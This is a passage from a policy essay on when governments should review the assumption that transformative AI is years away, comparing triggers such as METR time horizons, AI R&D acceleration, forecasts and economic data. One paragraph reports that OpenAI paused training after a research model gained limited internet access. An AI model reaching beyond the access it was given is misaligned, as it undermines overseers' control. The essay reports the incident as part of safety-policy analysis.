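The July revision settled that a company has not crossed the threshold if AI is only making up for a slowdown. Suppose capabilities have been growing ninefold a year, but good ideas are running out, and growth would now fall to threefold without AI. With AI, it stays at ninefold. AI is then doubling the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the speedup from AI and the shortage of ideas might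 keep cancelling out, and the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself.

That is a sensible reason, and the change did not make the threshold unreachable, because METR's 1.9 measures the actual rate of progress. But the change came shortly before Anthropic reported that it was close to doubling. The two people who judge whether the company has crossed the threshold also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect.

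Forbidding all changes would be a mistake, since organisations do choose bad triggers. Israel's Concept would have been safer if someone had rewritten its condition about aircraft after Egypt changed its plans. As a modest protection, companies could report results under both the old and the new definitions for a year after a change. Readers could then tell whether a company was below its threshold because of its results or because it had changed the definition.

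### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 in response to events rather than forecasts. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

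An event like that is much harder to dispute than an estimate of 1.9, so people can act on it without first agreeing about trends. OpenAI halted its most important work for eleven days, which is more than Anthropic's policy would necessarily require after a doubling of progress. The pauses also show that a company can stop, at least briefly, in a competitive market.

But an organisation that waits for an event gets no warning of it. This is acceptable if the first failure is mild and resembles the later ones, but dangerous if the first failure could be the worst. A short pause also leaves too little time for slow preparations such as training inspectors or passing a law, though it may be long enough to fix a particular fault and change some procedures. OpenAI, for example, now requires reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and release.

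### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

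The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $n$ points in a text, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Anyone with access to the models can calculate it in the same way on the same text, without surveying staff or deciding how to combine dozens of benchmarks. Perplexity also measures a level of ability, so nobody has to agree on what normal progress looked like before AI began contributing to it.

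Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company near the limit could keep improving its models while their perplexity stayed the same.

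The objection holds even though Kaplan works for a competitor. It is especially serious for a limit that companies would have to obey. An indicator that nobody has a reason to manipulate can become unreliable once money depends on it, and here the companies would train the models, calculate the score and decide where to put their effort. An outside body could make cheating harder by choosing secret texts and running the test itself, but this would not stop the shift to reinforcement learning.

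Perplexity could still be useful alongside task-based tests and measures of research speed. Companies would then have to agree in advance on what to do when the measures conflict and which outside body would resolve the conflict. Even a single index can give conflicting results, as with METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4, and at Anthropic two executives would make the decision.

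## Which review triggers could work for AI timelines

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which started an argument about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Yudkowsky (2017) had predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people could dispute every sign of approaching AGI in this way, so they would never all know at once that it was time to act.

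Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

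Yudkowsky doubts that AI could produce such an alarm, because any new achievement could mean that AI has advanced or that the task was easier to automate than people had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about both. Experts close to the work can be wrong too. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. This example is hand-picked, and Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. But he thinks a technology feels equally distant to most people whether it is decades away or almost here.

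At a conference he attended, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. His question is a good test of a planning assumption. An official who is sure that transformative AI is more than five years away should be able to list some things AI won't do in the next two years, and each could become a review trigger.

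Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, replied that real fire alarms don't work like this either. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks concern about most dangers grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking early.

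Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. As Grace would expect, many forecasters changed their predicted dates and OpenAI paused some of its work without a single decisive alarm. But people have disputed almost every important piece of evidence, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. These disputes matter less for a trigger, because it has to bind only the people who agreed to it in advance.

Several of Grace's remedies work in the same way. A fire warden has the authority to order people out, and a dean who writes an evacuation policy doesn't feel awkward each time the alarm rings. Someone can also write down in advance what would make her act, so that she can notice later if she is making excuses. Grace also suggests building an alarm based on a measure of risk. The alarm would trigger a call for specific people to take a specific precaution, and they would agree beforehand to respect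 that call.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest a way to choose what such an alarm should measure. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, map which ones depend on which, and pick out the "canaries", the milestones that many others depend on. For example, a few advances in training neural networks arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition all at once. The method is a prototype, and it has the same weakness as Israel's Concept in 1973, because experts who map only one route may miss another. Still, it gives a good reason to watch how much AI contributes to AI research, since faster research would bring many other milestones closer.

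### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest two review triggers, and the one for multi-week software projects may be months away. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would reach two-week tasks in March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June.

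However, RAND's trigger doesn't specify a success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported figures published by METR that put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but 25 minutes for 80%. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% success would delay the trigger by about nine months.

The other trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, is even more sensitive to its wording. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from Anthropic. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the company's approved code. By August, it was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The code figure already meets the trigger, but the figure for supervised work does not. If the supervised share kept rising by five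 percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027. A trigger therefore needs to specify exactly what is measured as well as the threshold, or people can choose the measure that gives the answer they want.

Sarma and colleagues also match responses to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what models can demonstrably do, even before release, and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting wastes money. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, provided that the laws and programmes already exist.

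The warning against automatic responses is a good argument against a rule such as "ban larger models when the horizon reaches a month", but a weaker one against review and cancellation triggers, because both leave the response open.

### Comparing six candidates

The table scores six possible triggers from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Depending on the criterion, a 3 means long warning, few false alarms, little room for manipulation or good visibility to outsiders. The scores are rough judgements. Adding them up would be misleading, because a trigger that outsiders cannot check is of little use to them even if it fires early.

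| Candidate | Warning | Few false alarms | Hard to game | Visible to outsiders | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A review, more testing of models |
| AI R&D acceleration | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Cancelling the assumption, emergency powers |
| Revised panel forecasts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | A review, or cancellation if the change lasts |
| Revenue or investment | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A review, planning for electricity demand |
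| Job losses and other economic effects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Releasing support for workers |
| A calendar date | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | A compulsory decision to renew |

**Task time horizon** has risen steeply without a large effect on the economy so far, so it could give long warning but also many false alarms. METR measures it on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models are much weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Companies can also train their models specifically for checkable tasks.

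Outsiders can follow METR's public time-horizon measurements, but according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases.

**AI R&D acceleration** bears most directly on how much warning time is left, but AI companies hold the evidence. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They suggest standard reports on the share of research contributions that come from AI, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how companies split spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outside auditors could then check the figures, which would raise both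 of the low scores.

**Revised forecasts from a standing panel** can reflect evidence that no single measure includes, and anyone can read them. But the dates can move because someone changed a model, as the AI Futures Project's did in December 2025. Panels can also be slow to adjust. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks two years in a row. Sarma and colleagues, who cite this experiment, consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal but give specific dates a low rating. A trigger should therefore use a change in probability that lasts for at least two rounds, not the median date.

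**Revenue or investment.** Large companies publish audited accounts every year, so their revenue and investment figures are relatively hard to fake, although a company can inflate its sales by investing in its own customers. The Government Office for Science notes that capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. This spending reflects investors' expectations, which would be wrong in a bubble. It is still a good reason to plan for more electricity demand, since data centres will use power whether or not their AI is transformative.

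**Job losses and other economic effects.** Official statistics are public, and an AI company can't easily change them, but they arrive late, and an ordinary recession could set off the trigger. The trigger comes far too late for creating a testing institute or passing a safety law. It suits payments to workers who have lost their jobs, if a government has already passed the law authorizing them and built the payment system.

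**A calendar date** contains no information about AI, so reviewers will usually find that nothing has changed. But it triggers a review even when a test has become too easy or a company has withheld data, which makes it a good backup for the other five triggers.

Several of the signals that outsiders can see most easily give little warning, and the one most closely tied to rapid acceleration is the hardest to see. A government that relies only on public data may have to accept more false alarms. To reduce them, it will probably need legal access to company records.

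### Back-testing the task time horizon

Suppose a government had set review triggers at 50% horizons of one hour and eight hours. According to official British figures, the 50% horizon was 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. A smooth curve between those two figures crosses one hour in March 2025 and eight hours in late December 2025, but real readings come in jumps.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog review of METR's work, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 50 minutes. METR added OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025. According to tdo, o3's first published score was 1 hour 32 minutes, so the one-hour trigger would have fired that day. The eight-hour trigger would have fired ten months later, on about 20 February 2026, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6.

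To see what those dates would have been worth, compare them with the lead times of three preparations:

- **A testing institute** takes about a year. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into an institute that November and published its first test results in May 2024.
- **A law** takes three years and three months, going by the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Most of its obligations started later still.
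- **A nuclear power station** takes more than ten years. Britain approved one at Hinkley Point in September 2016 and was still building it a decade later.

Allowing another year for the response delay, the preparations would be ready on these dates:

| Preparation | Ready if triggered at one hour | Ready if triggered at eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | April 2027 | February 2028 |
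| Law | July 2029 | May 2030 |
| Nuclear power station | After April 2036 | After February 2037 |

Nobody knows when the event will happen, so the comparison uses two assumed deadlines. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not by the end of 2027. With that deadline, only the institute would be ready, and only with the one-hour trigger. With a deadline at the end of 2030, the institute and the law would be ready with either trigger. The power station would be years late in every case, so a decision to build one can't wait for this kind of signal.

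To have the law in force by the end of 2027, the trigger would have had to fire by about September 2023, at a horizon of four minutes and six months before the official figures begin. Hardly anyone would have accepted a four-minute horizon as a reason to prepare for transformative AI. A government therefore has to use evidence that is available earlier, or draft the law before any trigger fires.

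The back-test also overstates how useful the one-hour trigger would have been, because METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and a government could have adopted the trigger only about a month before it fired. The eight-hour trigger is a fairer test. In March 2025 the best reading was 50 minutes and METR estimated a doubling time of seven months, so the eight-hour trigger was expected to fire in early 2027. It fired a year earlier because progress had sped up. *METR Time Horizons* puts annual growth at about threefold before 2024 and about tenfold since. Anyone who had planned around the expected date would have had half the time they expected before the trigger fired.

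#### How reliable the readings were

The readings are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people may have inflated the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting them might lower those horizons by about 30%. It could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 12-hour reading would fall to 8.4 hours with a 30% cut, which would still set off the trigger, but to 4.8 hours with a 60% cut, which would not.

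*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of about four months, such an error would make a trigger fire about five months early or late. That could decide whether the institute is ready on time, but it makes little difference to a power station.

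Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trigger at 20 minutes would have fired after relatively little progress, while a trigger at one hour is above the range where difficulty barely changed.

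METR sometimes revises old readings as well. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. The blog review, written after this change, lists o3's time horizon as nearly two hours. A rule should therefore specify whether the first published reading counts or a later correction can undo it.

In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The update with longer tasks came in November. Between those dates, a government whose review trigger was a time horizon of one working week could not have reliably told whether a model had crossed it. It would be safer to treat the loss of reliable measurements as a reason for a review, since a test usually stops being able to measure models because they have improved.

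### A worked rule

The rule below is an illustration, not a recommendation. An imaginary government adopts it on 1 January 2027 to decide when to review its assumption of "no transformative AI within five years". The thresholds are invented, and a real government would set its own based on its costs and possible losses.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The deputy prime minister signs the assumption. Five people outside government decide whether a trigger has fired. |
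| Period and expiry | The assumption covers the years to the end of 2031. It expires on 31 December 2027 unless the owner renews it and publishes the reasons. |
| Review triggers | A public model reaches a 50% horizon of 160 hours, or METR can no longer measure the best models. A forecasting panel puts the chance of transformative AI within five years above 15% in two quarterly rounds running. Auditors find that AI does more than half of a leading company's research with only high-level supervision. |
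| Cancellation triggers | The panel's figure stays above 30% for two rounds. Auditors find progress at two leading companies running at twice its earlier rate for two quarters, or three times for one quarter. A review takes more than three months. |
| Effect of cancellation | The assumption ends after 30 days unless the Cabinet renews it in a recorded vote. |
| Funded in advance | A testing institute, access to companies' unreleased models, a draft emergency law, and a reserve that pays for the first year of further preparations. |
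| Restoration | The panel's figure stays below 10% for four rounds, no other trigger fires for a year, and outside reviewers find that the change came from evidence and not from a new method. |

Outsiders decide whether a trigger has fired, because the owner of the planning assumption may want to keep the savings. Under the 1928 version of the Ten Year Rule, an official could only remind the Prime Minister about the yearly review. In this design, the assumption lapses if nobody does the review. The owner can still roll the horizon forward by renewing the assumption every year, but someone has to sign for each extra year.

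The gap between 30% for cancellation and 10% for restoration stops the government from changing course whenever a forecast shifts slightly. Requiring two rounds has the same purpose but adds a three-month delay.

Quarterly checks, a three-month review and about six months to spend the reserve can together take up to a year. By December 2027 the assumption covers only four more years, so the government can justify postponing only preparations that take three years or less. A law takes slightly longer, so drafting starts at once. The government has to decide about power stations separately.

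A government that adopted this rule now might have to hold a review almost immediately. LEAP's experts reportedly gave the "rapid" scenario, which could well count as transformative, a 23% chance by 2030. If the rule's panel agreed, its estimate would be above 15% in the first two rounds. Reviewers might still keep the assumption, but they would have to explain why a risk of that size was worth taking.

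### Three tests of the rule

Suppose the trigger raises a false alarm. A public model reaches 170 hours in June 2027, roughly in line with current trends, but reviewers find that it still needs people to choose research directions and check its judgement, so they keep the assumption. The review has taken only three months of a small team's time.

But the next model will probably exceed 160 hours too. If every new model triggers another review, people will start ignoring the reviews, and if the reviewers can choose any new threshold, they may set one too high to be reached. The rule could instead quadruple the threshold after each review, first to 640 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, reviews would be about seven months apart, or less if progress speeds up.

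A false cancellation would be more expensive. Restoring the assumption takes at least a year, during which the government pays for preparations it may not need. It could reduce this cost by spending the reserve on things that stay useful, such as trained staff.

Suppose that in a fast takeoff, auditors report in October 2027 that progress has doubled at two companies, and confirm it in January 2028. The assumption ends in February and the new money arrives by August. If transformative AI arrives in early 2029, an institute the government started building in August 2028 would be about half a year late, so only the preparations funded in advance would help.

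Such preparations can greatly shorten a response. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in six days in March 2020, partly because officials already had a draft bill for pandemic flu. A law passed that quickly gets little scrutiny, so it is best to debate its contents while it is still a draft.

Reviews could become almost useless if AI progress became extremely fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI fully automated AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that this estimate relies on uncertain data and assumes that no other bottleneck appears. At that speed, AI would advance as much during a three-month review as it would in two and a half years at today's rate. They conclude that governments have to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence appears. The rule's provision for a threefold speed-up saves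 one quarter, which might not be enough.

The Cabinet could ignore the review process by renewing the assumption every time a trigger fired, by no longer paying the panel, or by letting the assumption lapse and still spending nothing. Britain dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1932, but spending did not clearly increase for about two years. A reserve makes inaction harder because Parliament has already approved the money, but a government with a majority can cancel the reserve.

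The rule can make neglect more visible. A minister would have to sign a renewal against outside experts' advice, or vote for it on the record, and the opposition could cite that decision later. This might persuade a government to prepare if it was merely busy or afraid of looking foolish. A government that had decided not to prepare would probably accept the embarrassment, and might never fund the institute or the draft law.
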